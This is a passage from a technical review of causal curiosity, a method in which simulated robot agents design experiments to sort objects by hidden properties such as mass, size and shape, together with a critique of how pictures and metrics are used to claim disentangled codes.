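When the search ends, each block's cluster becomes its first bit. Which cluster gets 0 and which gets 1 is arbitrary. The agent then divides the training blocks by this bit and searches for a new experiment in each group. Those experiments give the second bit, and the division continues until the code has K bits, a number the researchers choose beforehand.

Sontakke and colleagues call this division an intervention on the agent's beliefs. A scientist studying size would use blocks of equal mass. The agent can't set a block's mass, but it can pick blocks it has classed as equally heavy. This is selection rather than intervention in the usual sense. If large blocks in the training set were usually heavy, sorting by mass would also sort by size, leaving little variation in size for the next experiment.

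The sorting also holds mass only roughly constant, because a "heavy" group can still contain blocks of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 kg. A stronger lift would split this group by mass again, and the reward doesn't prevent that. The two halves also don't have to be split by the same second factor. The second bit could stand for size among heavy blocks and shape among light ones, or the same value could mean "large" in one half and "small" in the other. Sontakke and colleagues report that each level of their tree corresponded to a single factor in their experiments, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

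The first level needs 1 experiment, the second 2 and the third 4, so training a K-bit code takes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(K−1) = 2^K − 1

experiments. For a new block, the agent performs only the K experiments along one path through the tree:

1. Reset the scene and perform the first experiment.
2. Assign the outcome to one of the two stored clusters, which gives the first bit.
3. Reset the scene and perform the experiment learned for blocks with that bit.
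4. Continue until the code has K bits.
5. Pass the finished code, together with the usual observations, to the policy that performs the task.

With three factors, the agent needs 7 experiments in training and 3 for a new block, while with ten factors it needs 1,023 and 10. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that the number of training experiments grows exponentially and argue that a human who varied one factor at a time would face the same difficulty. With a fixed set of blocks, the number of runs grows more slowly than the number of experiments, because each plan runs only on the blocks in its own group. Each level therefore takes as many runs as the first, for a total of 54,000 with three levels and 60 blocks. But with K factors, the last level has 2^(K−1) groups, and each needs at least two blocks to compare, so the training set must contain at least 2^K blocks.

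The tree would be unnecessary if every experiment responded to exactly one factor. The same lift would classify all blocks correctly, whatever their size or shape, and K experiments would be enough. Holding earlier factors roughly constant helps when an experiment responds to several factors. It may also stop the search from finding the same experiment again, but the finer splits by mass show that it does not always do so.

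### Which experiments the agents found

Sontakke and colleagues used the robot hand and simulator of Ahmed and colleagues, with one object at a time. They trained agents on three collections of objects.

| Collection | Objects | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 5 | mass from 0.1 to 0.5 kg |
| SizeMass | 30 | the same masses, and sizes from 0.05 to 0.1 m |
| ShapeSizeMass | 60 | the same masses and sizes, as cubes or spheres |

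To compare objects by mass, some agents learned to grasp and lift them. Agents trained with other random seeds lifted the objects by bracing them against the arena wall. To distinguish cubes from spheres, agents learned a gentle push that made the spheres roll. The researchers also show a toss and a movement that lifts and spins the object.

The agents' experiments depended on what they observed. Agents that observed only the object's height learned to lift it. Light objects rose, then fell and bounced when the hand dropped them, while the height of heavy ones hardly changed. Agents that observed only one horizontal coordinate tested mass by pushing along that direction. Pushing could test mass because friction was the same for every object, so none of the three collections tests the case that motivates the method, in which the agent has to tell a heavy block from a rough floor.

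The researchers also applied the reward to four simulated walking robots whose body mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal. A two-legged running robot called Half-Cheetah learned a front flip, a one-legged robot learned to hop, and a four-legged one learned to rear up on its hind legs. These results show that the reward can produce informative movements without a task, but they can't show that it separates factors, since only mass varied.

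The main evidence for separation is a picture of part of the tree for ShapeSizeMass. Sontakke and colleagues conclude that their agents learned an interpretable code without supervision, but they give no R² matrix, F1 score or other measure of separation. R² would be too strict for a binary code, because even a perfect bit for mass can't distinguish two heavy blocks of different mass. If masses are evenly spread and the threshold is in the middle, the bit explains 75% of their variance. An F1 score for each bit and each factor would have been a fairer test.

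### Using the experiments for other tasks

Lifting a block to learn whether it is heavy is also useful practice for lifting it to a given height. Sontakke and colleagues tested this by training a planner with causal curiosity for 600,000 time steps, then retraining it on a reward for either lifting a block to a set height or making one move in a set direction. A planner trained on the task reward from the start reached the same final performance, but more slowly.

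Agents reportedly learned skills through curiosity with about 2.5 times less data than a planner needed to learn similar behaviour from a task reward. This figure concerns the movements and is not evidence about the code. The tasks also closely resemble the experiments, so the figure may not apply to tasks that need other movements.

Giving the planner both rewards at once worked less well. The two rewards conflict, because the task reward is highest when the hand lifts every block, while causal curiosity is highest when it lifts some blocks and clearly fails to lift the others.

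### Does the code help with unfamiliar blocks?

In separate tests, a policy network received the code along with the ordinary observations and learned to move a block to a target position and orientation. In TransferMass, it trained on 10 blocks weighing 0.1 to 0.5 kg and was tested on blocks weighing 0.7 and 0.75 kg. TransferSizeMass used the same test masses, but the training blocks also came in two sizes, 0.01 and 0.05 m, and both test blocks were 0.05 m wide. The researchers avoided large, light test blocks because these made it easier to reach the goal by accident.

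They compared this agent with two others that had the same kind of network but no code:

- The Generalist trained on the same blocks as the agent with the code.
- The Specialist started from random weights and trained only on the test blocks, to show how hard the test tasks were.

Over 10 random seeds, the agent with the code clearly outperformed both, and its lead over the Generalist was larger when size varied as well as mass. The researchers also trained agents to stack two blocks of different mass into a stable tower, which requires putting the heavier block at the bottom.

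The network in these tests had 57 inputs in TransferMass and 58 in TransferSizeMass, which leaves 1 and 2 bits for the code. A 1-bit code can't mix two factors across several bits. In each setting, both test blocks were also heavier than any training block, and where size varied, both had the larger size. If the classification worked as intended, both test blocks received the same code, which could lead the policy to treat them like the heavy training blocks but couldn't help it distinguish between them.

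The comparison with the Generalist shows that information about a block's hidden properties helps, but it doesn't test whether keeping the properties in separate bits helps, because no agent received the same information in a mixed form. A simple two-bit control would replace (m, s) with (m, e), where m is 1 for heavy blocks, s is 1 for large ones, and e is 1 if m and s are equal. The new pair still determines both properties, but if all four combinations are equally common, e alone gives no information about either property.

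Another useful control would be to give the Generalist the raw trajectories from the same experiments. Unlike the Generalist, the agent with the code had, in effect, handled every block before the task began. A third control would use a continuous code computed from those trajectories.

### How much help the method receives

Causal curiosity uses no factor labels, but it relies heavily on other help. During its experiments, the agent receives the object's position and orientation directly. An agent with a camera would also need an encoder, and changes in lighting or background could produce clusters unrelated to the object's properties.

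The researchers also chose which factors to vary. SizeMass and ShapeSizeMass are harder tests than Mass because an experiment's outcome could depend on a mixture of factors.

Sontakke and colleagues give the agent a further hint by setting K, the depth of the tree, in advance. The recursion has no other stopping rule. The code would leave out a factor if the tree had too few levels, while extra levels would make the agent keep dividing groups by whatever differences remained, for instance by sorting heavy blocks into heavy and very heavy. Resetting the scene and repeating identical actions on every object would also be much harder with a real robot than in a simulator.

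### Continuous codes for hidden properties

Most research on hidden properties uses continuous codes instead of bits. In a hidden-parameter model, a network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and a vector z, which stays fixed within an episode. Training adjusts the network and the vectors together so that the predictions fit the observed trajectories. For a new block, the agent infers only z from a few interactions and then uses it to plan or act.

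Perez and colleagues extend this approach from the dynamics to the reward. In their example, a robot arm has an unknown payload, which affects how the arm moves, and an unknown goal, which affects what earns a reward. Their simplest model uses one continuous vector, z, for everything hidden. Unlike a bit, z can represent that one block is slightly heavier than another. But accurate predictions don't require z to represent the payload and the goal in separate parts, since the prediction network could learn to undo a rotation of z.

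Sontakke and colleagues state that hidden-parameter methods fail to learn disentangled codes, but they didn't test this or directly compare such codes with their own. The Generalist and the Specialist, which follow baselines from Perez and colleagues, have no hidden-parameter code.

*Learning and Understanding a Disentangled Feature Representation for Hidden Parameters* (Reale and Russell, 2022) shows how to keep temporary information out of a continuous code. Its world model has a memory h_t that summarises the episode so far. During training, the model predicts the next state twice, once with the current memory and once with the memory from another random moment in the same episode. This favours information that stays true for the whole episode, such as a block's mass, over information that soon becomes useless, such as where the block was at step 3 when the model is predicting at step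 40.

Two memories can still look different and mean the same thing. Reale and Russell therefore define the distance between memories h_i and h_j by their effect on predictions:

d(h_i, h_j) = average of ‖f(s, a, h_i) − f(s, a, h_j)‖₁ over many pairs of states and actions.

Here f is the world model's prediction. A second network then maps the memories to points that lie this far apart. Two episodes end up close together if their hidden properties have similar effects.

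The researchers tested the method on gravity in a game where a car must climb a hill, motor strength in a robot arm, and payload and air temperature for a drone. For each application, they trained on 5,000 unlabelled episodes, then used 30 labelled episodes to classify or estimate the hidden property in 100 others. Both versions of the method clearly outperformed an ordinary world model's memory. The second network helped slightly in the car game and considerably for the robot arm and the drone.

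They also measured which observations each hidden property affects by comparing a world model with memory to one without. A ratio near 1 means that memory made little difference. For payload, the ratio was 5.25 for the drone's vertical speed and 0.98 for its battery level. For air temperature, it was 1.00 for the speed at which the drone pitches and 8.26 for its battery level. These ratios could help a person identify an unnamed hidden property.

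Reale and Russell use "disentangled" in a narrower sense than usual. Their method separates one hidden property from the changing state. When they studied the drone's payload, they gave the model the temperature, and vice versa. The tree of experiments is meant to separate several hidden properties, which Reale and Russell leave to future work. Their agents also acted at random while collecting data instead of choosing informative actions.

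More recent evidence confirms that hidden properties are easy to find in continuous codes. In *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025), linear probes recovered hidden properties from the codes of robot interaction videos in all five tasks tested. The codes were sequences of features from DINOv2, a general image network used without further training. The videos therefore contained the information, and the code didn't need to be designed to capture it. Because the probes used the whole code, this result doesn't show whether different properties are stored in separate parts.

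### Later work on causal curiosity

In *GalilAI*, Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) reused their reward to detect when something that was constant during training has changed. In their example, an agent that has trained on blocks of different mass fails to lift one. The block may be heavy, or one of the robot's motors may be broken. The agent collects the training blocks it considers most similar, here the heavy ones, adds the new case and searches for an experiment that divides them into two groups. The reward allows groups of one, so the new case can end up alone. If it does, the agent concludes that such a change has occurred.

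This comes closer to the heavy-or-rough problem than the original experiments, because the agent has to choose between two explanations for the same failure. With the robot hand, the method raised no false alarms in the reported tests, and it always detected a change in how often the robot received observations. It was less reliable for small changes. For two of the three walking robots, it often missed a 20% change in body mass, and it had difficulty with gravity close to the normal value. To detect changes in gravity while ignoring body mass, the agent learned to fall freely, since heavy and light bodies fall with the same acceleration. But the method outputs only a yes or no, and the agent doesn't add the new factor to its code.

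In *Autonomous Robotic Arm Manipulation for Planetary Missions using Causal Machine Learning*, McDonnell, Arana-Catania and Upadhyay (2024) applied causal curiosity to a simulated arm modelled on the one on NASA's Curiosity rover. The arm sorted 25 cm cubes by mass, friction or gravity, one factor at a time. Increasing the number of candidate actions in each round from 10 to 60 raised the average F1 score from 0.71–0.81, depending on the factor, to 0.96–0.97.

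McDonnell and colleagues emphasise that the arm needs no prior knowledge of the objects. However, 70% of their reward is the F1 score, so the search uses labels. A rover on another planet wouldn't have these labels for unfamiliar rocks. Arana-Catania and Guo later used a similar reward to test how well the method works when a second factor varies.

He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, also give a policy a code for hidden properties, but use a continuous vector instead of bits. A network receives observations of the robot handling a block and predicts what would happen from a changed starting point. The vector it uses for this prediction becomes the code. On a pushing task with changing goals, agents with the code reached about the same success as an agent trained on a fixed goal (above 0.9 out of 1), while an agent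 without the code reached about 0.8. A code learned from pushing also improved training on a picking task. He and colleagues didn't compare their vector with the original bits or test whether its parts represent separate factors.

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses the idea that causal links can open and close. Pushing a door opens it only if the door is unlocked, so no single causal graph describes the door in both states. The method assigns each observed state to the nearest vector in a codebook, a learned list of vectors, and each vector has its own causal graph. The agent earns a reward for interventions in states where it is still unsure which links exist. In one test with unfamiliar states, the model's predictions were right 63% of the time, and 48% without the step that checks links by intervention. These results varied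 by about 14 and 8 percentage points, respectively, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The codes record which causal rules apply in the current state, whereas the bits in causal curiosity record the values of hidden properties such as mass.

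## What do pictures of a hierarchical or binary code show?

The main evidence that causal curiosity separates hidden properties is a drawing of its tree of experiments. Researchers who study other agents' codes also rely on pictures, often because they have no list of true factors to score the codes against. Pictures can reveal behaviour that a score would miss, such as an agent lifting blocks by bracing them against a wall. But very different codes can produce the same picture.

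### The tree and its plots

Sontakke and colleagues present their drawing of the tree for 60 objects as evidence that each level corresponds to one factor. They leave out part of the tree for brevity and give no separation score with the drawing.

The drawing includes a plot of the objects' trajectories made with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the first two or three directions shows each trajectory, originally a long list of numbers, as a single point. The agent chose the experiment because its outcomes fell into two distant groups, so two separate clouds of points would confirm only that the search worked. To see what divides the groups, a reader needs the mass, size and shape of the object whose trajectory each point represents.

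Another figure plots height against time, with one line per block, for an agent that observed only the blocks' height. This plot is easier to interpret because its axes are physical quantities. The lines show that the experiment involves lifting the blocks and that some blocks resist. If the blocks differ only in mass, the groups of lines must reflect mass. In a mixed collection, large blocks might also be harder to grip, so the researchers would need to colour the lines by size and by shape to rule this out.

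### A tree that looks perfect and isn't

Suppose a collection has eight blocks, one for each combination of mass, size and shape. The first experiment sorts them by mass. A gentle push then sorts the light blocks by shape, because the spheres roll away. The heavy spheres barely move, so the agent chooses a different experiment for the heavy blocks, which sorts them by size. The third experiment in each branch sorts by the remaining factor.

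| Mass | Size | Shape | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | large | sphere | 1 1 1 |
| heavy | large | cube | 1 1 0 |
| heavy | small | sphere | 1 0 1 |
| heavy | small | cube | 1 0 0 |
| light | large | sphere | 0 1 1 |
| light | large | cube | 0 0 1 |
| light | small | sphere | 0 1 0 |
| light | small | cube | 0 0 0 |

Each experiment sorts its blocks by one factor without a mistake, and the two outcomes can be as far apart as one likes. All eight codes differ, so a probe on the whole code could recover every factor. But the second digit means size for heavy blocks and shape for light ones. Over all eight blocks, it matches size in six cases and fails to match in two. The mutual information between the digit and size is therefore

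2 · (3/8) · log₂[(3/8) / (1/4)] + 2 · (1/8) · log₂[(1/8) / (1/4)] ≈ 0.19 bits.

A digit that held size alone would carry 1 bit. The same calculation gives 0.19 bits for shape. A table with one row per digit and one column per factor, computed over all the blocks, reveals the problem:

| | Mass | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second digit | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Third digit | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

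The training procedure of Sontakke and colleagues doesn't rule out such a tree, because it searches each branch independently. A partial drawing that followed only the heavy blocks would hide the problem, because it would show mass, then size, then shape, with one factor per level. Their tree may have this structure throughout, but a reader can't confirm it without the missing branches or a table.

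The table can also mislead, because the labels 0 and 1 are arbitrary in each branch. Suppose the second experiment sorts by size in both branches, but 1 means "large" for heavy blocks and "small" for light ones. Over all eight blocks, the second digit then carries no information about size, although the tree tests one factor per level. A second table, with a row for each experiment instead of each digit, distinguishes this tree from the mixed one. In the mixed tree, the experiment on heavy blocks carries 1 bit about size and the one on light blocks carries 1 bit about shape. With swapped labels, both experiments carry 1 bit about size, and relabelling one branch fixes the code.

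### Latent traversals

Researchers usually use a latent traversal to illustrate a code with continuous parts or many possible values. They change one part of an image's code in small steps, and a decoder turns each version into an image. If the only change across these images is a block sliding sideways, that part of the code seems to hold the block's horizontal position.

That conclusion can be wrong even when only one property changes along the row. Suppose the first part of a code is a block's position p, and the second is p + s, where s is its size. The decoder recovers the size by subtracting the first part from the second. If the second part increases while the first stays fixed, the block grows without moving, so the second part seems to hold only size. But if position and size are independent and have equal variance, the second part predicts each with an R² of 0.5. Only the traversal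 of the first part reveals the problem, because the block moves and shrinks at the same time, so a figure needs to include every part of the code.

*Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024) uses traversals as its main evidence of separation. Its method, ALDA, gives each of the code's 12 parts its own short list of permitted values, and each traversal moves one part from the lowest of these values to the highest. In images of a simulated walking robot, one part changed the tilt of the torso and another the angle of the left hip. When the agent trained in scenes with changing colours, the parts for colour seemed separate from those for the robot's movement. The main figure shows selected parts, and an appendix shows them all.

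The paper's reason for using pictures is that every known separation score requires the true factors. That reason is weak here because the simulator computes the robot's joint angles at every step. The researchers even chose the code's length based on how many such values the simulator provides. They could have used these values to compute an R² matrix for the robot's pose, though not for every detail of the background.

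Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, applied ALDA to a real robot arm that learned from 200 human demonstrations instead of rewards. They chose both the starting images and the parts of the code to change at random, which guards against showing only the best rows of images. Changing one part moved a cube along the table. In other rows the images jumped, for instance from a cube on the table to a cube in the gripper.

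Batra and Sukhatme suggest two explanations for the jumps. Each part can take only a limited number of values, and training may have taught the agent to attend to the cube mainly before and after the lift. The jumps also make it unclear which factor the part represents. A cube in the gripper is usually higher than one on the table, and the gripper is closed around it, so the part could represent the cube's height, the state of the gripper or both. A traversal can't distinguish these possibilities if the decoder has hardly ever received images that don't fit this pattern. A test in the simulator that Batra and Sukhatme also used could distinguish them, because a researcher can place a cube at any height with the gripper open.

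A traversal can't directly show a property that doesn't appear in a single image, such as mass. To visualise a part of the code that supposedly encodes mass, a researcher would have to decode a whole predicted sequence, such as an object being pushed, for each value of that part.

### Pictures for codes without a decoder

Some methods have an encoder but no decoder, including ACF, which compares each action with doing nothing. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues therefore made two other kinds of picture, also called traversals, to accompany their R² matrices. The pictures for Taxi show how the mean observation changes with the value of one part of the code. Averaging images blurs whatever varies between them and leaves the rest sharp. If the part holds the taxi's column, for example, the average shows a taxi smeared along that column.

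However, averaging images that share a code value is not an intervention, so correlated factors change together across the averages. In Taxi, the passenger changes position only by riding in the taxi, so the taxi's average position could shift with the value of a part of the code even if that part held only the passenger's position.

For DoorKey, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues show random observations that share a particular value of one part of the code, and the reader looks for what they have in common. This avoids blurring, and random selection prevents the researchers from choosing only flattering examples. But a few images can share a property by chance. Suppose the reader sees four images per value and checks three independent yes-or-no properties, each equally likely to be true or false. Even if the part is pure noise, all four images will match on at least one property about 33%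 of the time. With ten images, this falls to 0.6%.

The DoorKey figure also shows only the elements that the agent can control: its own position and direction, the key, and whether the door is open. It leaves out the door's position, so it does not show ACF's failure to identify the door's vertical coordinate, which is visible in the R² matrix.

Another option is to train a decoder after the code has been learned. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) does this for world models that predict codes instead of images. The study froze the codes, trained a small decoder to rebuild the original images, and plotted the decoder's output for one held-out image at several stages of training. The reconstructions became steadily more accurate because the decoder improved, while the code stayed the same. A good final reconstruction shows that the code contains the information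 needed to rebuild the image, but not how the code arranges it.

### Maps of whole codes

Many researchers map whole codes instead of examining one part at a time. Each point on the map is the code of one observation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces such maps back to 2016, when researchers drew them for an agent that played Atari games. Besides PCA, the common methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), which are designed to keep neighbouring codes close together on the map.

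t-SNE, UMAP and PCA maps can show which observations an encoder treats as similar, but not whether each factor has its own part of the code. t-SNE uses only the distances between codes, and rotating a code leaves those distances unchanged. The code (mass, size) separates the two factors and (mass + size, mass − size) mixes them, but t-SNE can produce the same maps from both if they are scaled to the same spread. The same is true of UMAP with ordinary distances, and of PCA, except that its maps may be mirror images.

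Even the clusters on a map can mislead. For each pair of codes at distance d_ij, t-SNE computes how likely point i is to pick point j as its neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²).

The sum runs over all points other than i. The width σ_i depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours given significant weight. t-SNE then arranges the points on a plane so that a similar formula, applied to their new positions, gives probabilities close to the original ones.

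Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the possible t-SNE maps, because the constant cancels from the fraction t-SNE computes. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between codes in the same cluster and 9 between codes in different clusters, so the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.44. The score falls to 0.04, but the possible maps are the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that a perfectly clustered map can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters.

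A t-SNE map can also hide clusters. Earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE shows round clusters that are far enough apart, but when Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters, the map no longer showed them. They also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others. An unusual observation, such as a block with a property the agent has never encountered, may therefore appear inside an ordinary cluster.

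*Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a finding by the neuroscientist Shinn that PCA produces wave-like components from signals that merely change smoothly over time. Plotting these components against each other often gives curves that look meaningful. An agent's observations usually change smoothly too, so a neat curve through the codes of an episode isn't evidence that the agent has discovered anything about its environment.

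### Clusters in a world model's codes

In *CODEX*, Mathes, Inman and colleagues (2023) looked for important events in the codes of DreamerV2, an agent with a world model. They reduced its 2,048-number codes to two dimensions with UMAP, then applied HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and marks the rest as noise.

Mathes and colleagues give the example of an episode of a grid game with a key and a locked door. The 24 codes formed three clusters along an arc, in chronological order. The codes moved from the first cluster to the second when the agent picked up the key at step 5, and to the third when the door opened at step 14. The researchers report that other episodes looked similar.

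The three clusters appeared after the researchers lowered the minimum cluster size to five, which was reasonable because 24 points can't form three clusters of ten. The match with the events is also unlikely to be chance. A sequence of 24 steps can be cut into three stretches of at least five in 55 ways, and only one of them has both cuts in the right places.

But the match doesn't show that the code has one part for the key and another for the door. Picking up the key and opening the door both change the image, and each change lasts for many steps. A map of the raw images might have the same clusters, so it is an important control. The paper's silhouette scores above 0.9 don't show separate parts either, because they describe clusters of sentences about the game, not clusters of codes.

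In the strategy game StarCraft II, HDBSCAN marked every code in every episode as noise. Mathes and colleagues suggest that it did better on the grid game because that game was simpler and its model had trained for longer. The StarCraft codes may still contain information about the game. If many units move independently, their combined positions may fill the space evenly, leaving no dense groups for HDBSCAN to find, even when the code stores each unit's position separately.

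### An untrained network with the same structure

*Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) shows why maps need an untrained control. The researchers trained agents to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some agents received camera images, while others received codes from a VAE already trained on 10,000 images. The researchers recorded the 64 numbers inside each policy network during three successful episodes, reduced them to three with PCA, and coloured each point by reward.

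| Policy network | Input | Points with similar reward close together? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | VAE codes | yes |
| Trained | images | yes |
| Untrained | VAE codes | yes |
| Untrained | images | no |

As the third row shows, a network with random weights also organised its inputs by reward, and the result was the same for four ways of drawing the weights. McInroe and colleagues conclude that the VAE codes already had this structure and that the random network passed it on. Without the third row, the first would suggest that the policy network had learned to organise its inputs this way.

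Even the structure in the VAE codes may be less remarkable than it looks. Until the arm lifts the object, the reward rises as the gripper gets closer to it. Time, distance and reward therefore change together in a successful episode, so any code that changes smoothly as the arm moves will place similar rewards near each other. Including failed episodes, in which the gripper approaches and then moves away, would help separate reward from time.

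The maps were more informative about a failure. When the object's position varied between episodes, all the points from an image-based policy collapsed into one because the network gave the same output for every image. That agent never learned the task, whereas agents using VAE codes succeeded in nearly 40% of attempts.

### Recent maps with better controls

Newer studies still use the same kinds of map, but some add the missing comparisons. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) takes 10,000 evenly spaced states of a simple environment and shows t-SNE maps of their codes before training and after two kinds of training. The even spacing prevents anyone from choosing convenient states. An encoder trained only to predict future codes lost the layout of the environment, and adding a term that pushes codes to be orthogonal preserved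 it better. The paper also concludes that the prediction-only encoder gave different states similar codes, but t-SNE ignores the overall scale of distances, so supporting this conclusion requires the distances between the codes themselves.

*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) shows t-SNE maps of codes for positions in a maze. It also reports the rank correlation between the distance between two codes and the length of the shortest path between their positions. The code also depends on a planning horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

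| Horizon | Positions up to 8 steps apart | Positions further apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

At a horizon of 1, the code orders nearby positions almost perfectly but doesn't show which distant positions are further away. A reader could easily mistake the gaps between distant regions on a map for real distances, which the paper warns against. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) similarly prints distances from the full code above its PCA maps and calls them the more reliable comparison, because each map uses a different encoder and projection.

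*CLAW* (2026) maps codes of actions instead of states. Its model infers a code for the action from two successive images of the survival game Crafter, without being told which action the player took. The researchers used the true actions only to colour the finished map, where related behaviours formed coherent regions. Using labels this way is legitimate in a test, but the map shows only that the code as a whole reflects the action.

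### What a picture needs beside it

A claim that a code separates factors needs a score that would change if the factors were mixed. The score can be an R² matrix for traversals and maps, or the two tables of mutual information for a tree. Researchers working in simulators can usually compute these scores for at least some factors.

They also need results from several random seeds and, for a tree, the number of runs that produced one factor per level. For t-SNE and UMAP, they should redraw the map with other seeds and settings, since the layout can change even if the code doesn't.

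The right untrained control depends on the picture. For a map, the controls are the same map drawn for an encoder with random weights and for the raw observations. For a tree, researchers could replace each chosen experiment with a random sequence of actions. Random experiments also produce a complete tree, because a clustering algorithm that has to return two groups will do so for almost any outcomes. Comparing the tables for the two trees would show how much the search for good experiments contributed.

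Researchers should show every part of the code or choose examples at random before looking at them. If only 3 of a code's 12 parts give clean traversals, a figure that shows only those 3 can look perfect. Three parts chosen at random would have a 1 in 220 chance of all being clean.

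## When does an experiment isolate a single factor?

In causal curiosity, when the outcomes of an experiment fall into two tight, distant groups, Sontakke and colleagues infer that a single factor caused the difference. They record each block's group as a digit for that factor. The method depends on this inference, which can fail because two factors can together produce two perfect groups and a single factor may produce none.

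### Two causes, two tight groups

In this example, a hand tries to lift eight blocks with four different masses and two sizes. In one experiment, the hand opens wide enough to grip every block and lifts with a fixed strength, so only mass affects the outcome. In another, the fingers open to only 7 cm, so they can't grip the 10 cm blocks. The heights in the table are invented.

| Mass | Size | Height with wide grip | Height with narrow grip |
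|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 5 cm | 8.0 cm | 8.0 cm |
| 0.1 kg | 10 cm | 8.0 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.2 kg | 5 cm | 7.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 0.2 kg | 10 cm | 7.5 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.4 kg | 5 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 0.4 kg | 10 cm | 0.5 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.5 kg | 5 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.5 kg | 10 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

The causal curiosity reward is the smallest distance between the groups minus the largest distance within each. If distance is the difference in height, both experiments score 7 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 6. The reward therefore does not favor the wide grip, although only the wide grip sorts the blocks by mass. The narrow grip gives a 1 to blocks that are both light and small. That digit carries 0.31 bits of information about mass and 0.31 bits about size, whereas the wide grip's digit carries 1 bit about mass and none about size.

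Sontakke and colleagues justify their reward by arguing that outcomes with fewer causes have shorter descriptions, since independent causes each add information. The narrow grip is a counterexample, because its outcome has more causes than the wide grip's but a shorter description. Both mass and size affect whether the narrow grip lifts a block, but the outcome is only a yes or no, so the rest of the information about them is lost. Recording each block's group takes 1 bit per block for the wide grip and only 0.81 bits for the narrow one, because its groups are unequal.

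Their definition of a causal factor doesn't exclude the narrow grip either. It requires that changing the factor change the outcome, which is true of mass among the small blocks and of size among the light ones. The ideal of an experiment in which only one hidden property affects each step would exclude the grip, but the agent can't check whether an experiment meets it.

A poor first experiment also makes the rest of the tree less useful. The narrow grip lifts only light, small blocks, so the next experiment in that group can only separate 0.1 kg from 0.2 kg. If the next experiment in the other group separates light blocks from heavy ones, heavy small blocks and heavy large blocks get the same two-digit code.

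In physics, a threshold often depends on several factors. A push moves a resting block only if it exceeds μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the mass and g the gravitational acceleration. The four combinations of mass (0.2 or 0.6 kg) and friction coefficient (0.3 or 0.9) require forces of about 0.6, 1.8, 1.8 and 5.3 newtons, so a push of 1 newton moves only the light block with low friction. The outcomes form two clear groups, but the agent can't tell whether a block that didn't move is heavy, has high friction, or both.

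### One cause, no groups

Suppose five blocks differ only in mass, and a push moves them 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 cm. Mass is the only cause of the differences, and each block's mass can be determined exactly from its distance. But the distances are evenly spaced, so no gap divides them into distinct groups. Splitting the blocks into {10, 8, 6} and {4, 2} scores 2 − 4 − 2 = −4, as does a cut between any other two neighbours. In general, n outcomes with equal steps of g score (3 − n)g.

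An experiment that spreads the same five blocks twice as far apart scores −8, so the reward falls as the measurement becomes more sensitive. When the masses are evenly spaced, an experiment that measures them well therefore scores lower than leaving the blocks alone, which scores 0. The reward is positive only if the gap between the groups is wider than the two groups' spreads combined.

Sontakke and colleagues' agents avoided this problem because lifting has a threshold, which splits evenly spaced masses into two groups. But whether a block crosses a threshold often depends on several factors, as with the narrow grip, so rewarding thresholds can also lead the agent to experiments whose outcomes depend on more than one factor.

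### A test with one factor

Arana-Catania and Guo examined both problems in the simulator that Sontakke and colleagues had used. The robot hand made the same six movements on each of 20 versions of a cube. Ten versions had low values of the factor under test (for example, masses of 0.01–0.17 kg) and ten had high values (0.34–0.50 kg). In all but one experiment, the gap between the two ranges was as wide as each range. The five factors were mass, size, gravity, lateral friction, which resists sliding, and spinning friction, which resists turning on the spot.

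Two planners searched for the best movements. One used the cross-entropy method, as in the original work, and the other used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a neural network to choose the movements. Neither planner could adjust the movements for individual cubes, because all 20 cubes had to receive the same movements for their outcomes to be comparable.

The reward was the F1 score plus 0.1 times the silhouette score. Because the F1 score is computed from labels, the reward guided the search toward a particular factor and indicated whether it had succeeded. Successes in these tests therefore don't show that an agent without labels would find the same experiments. Failures are more informative, because the planners failed even with the correct grouping built into their reward.

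When only one factor varied, both planners sorted all five factors perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. The silhouette scores averaged 0.90 for the cross-entropy method and 0.87 for PPO.

The F1 score remained 1.00 when Arana-Catania and Guo made the ranges much narrower. They kept the lower and upper thirds of a range, divided each third in the same way, and repeated this until the two groups to be separated had masses of, for example, 10.0–10.2 g and 10.4–10.7 g. They tested one such pair at each end of every factor's range. Silhouette scores rose on average by about 6% for the cross-entropy method and 13% for PPO.

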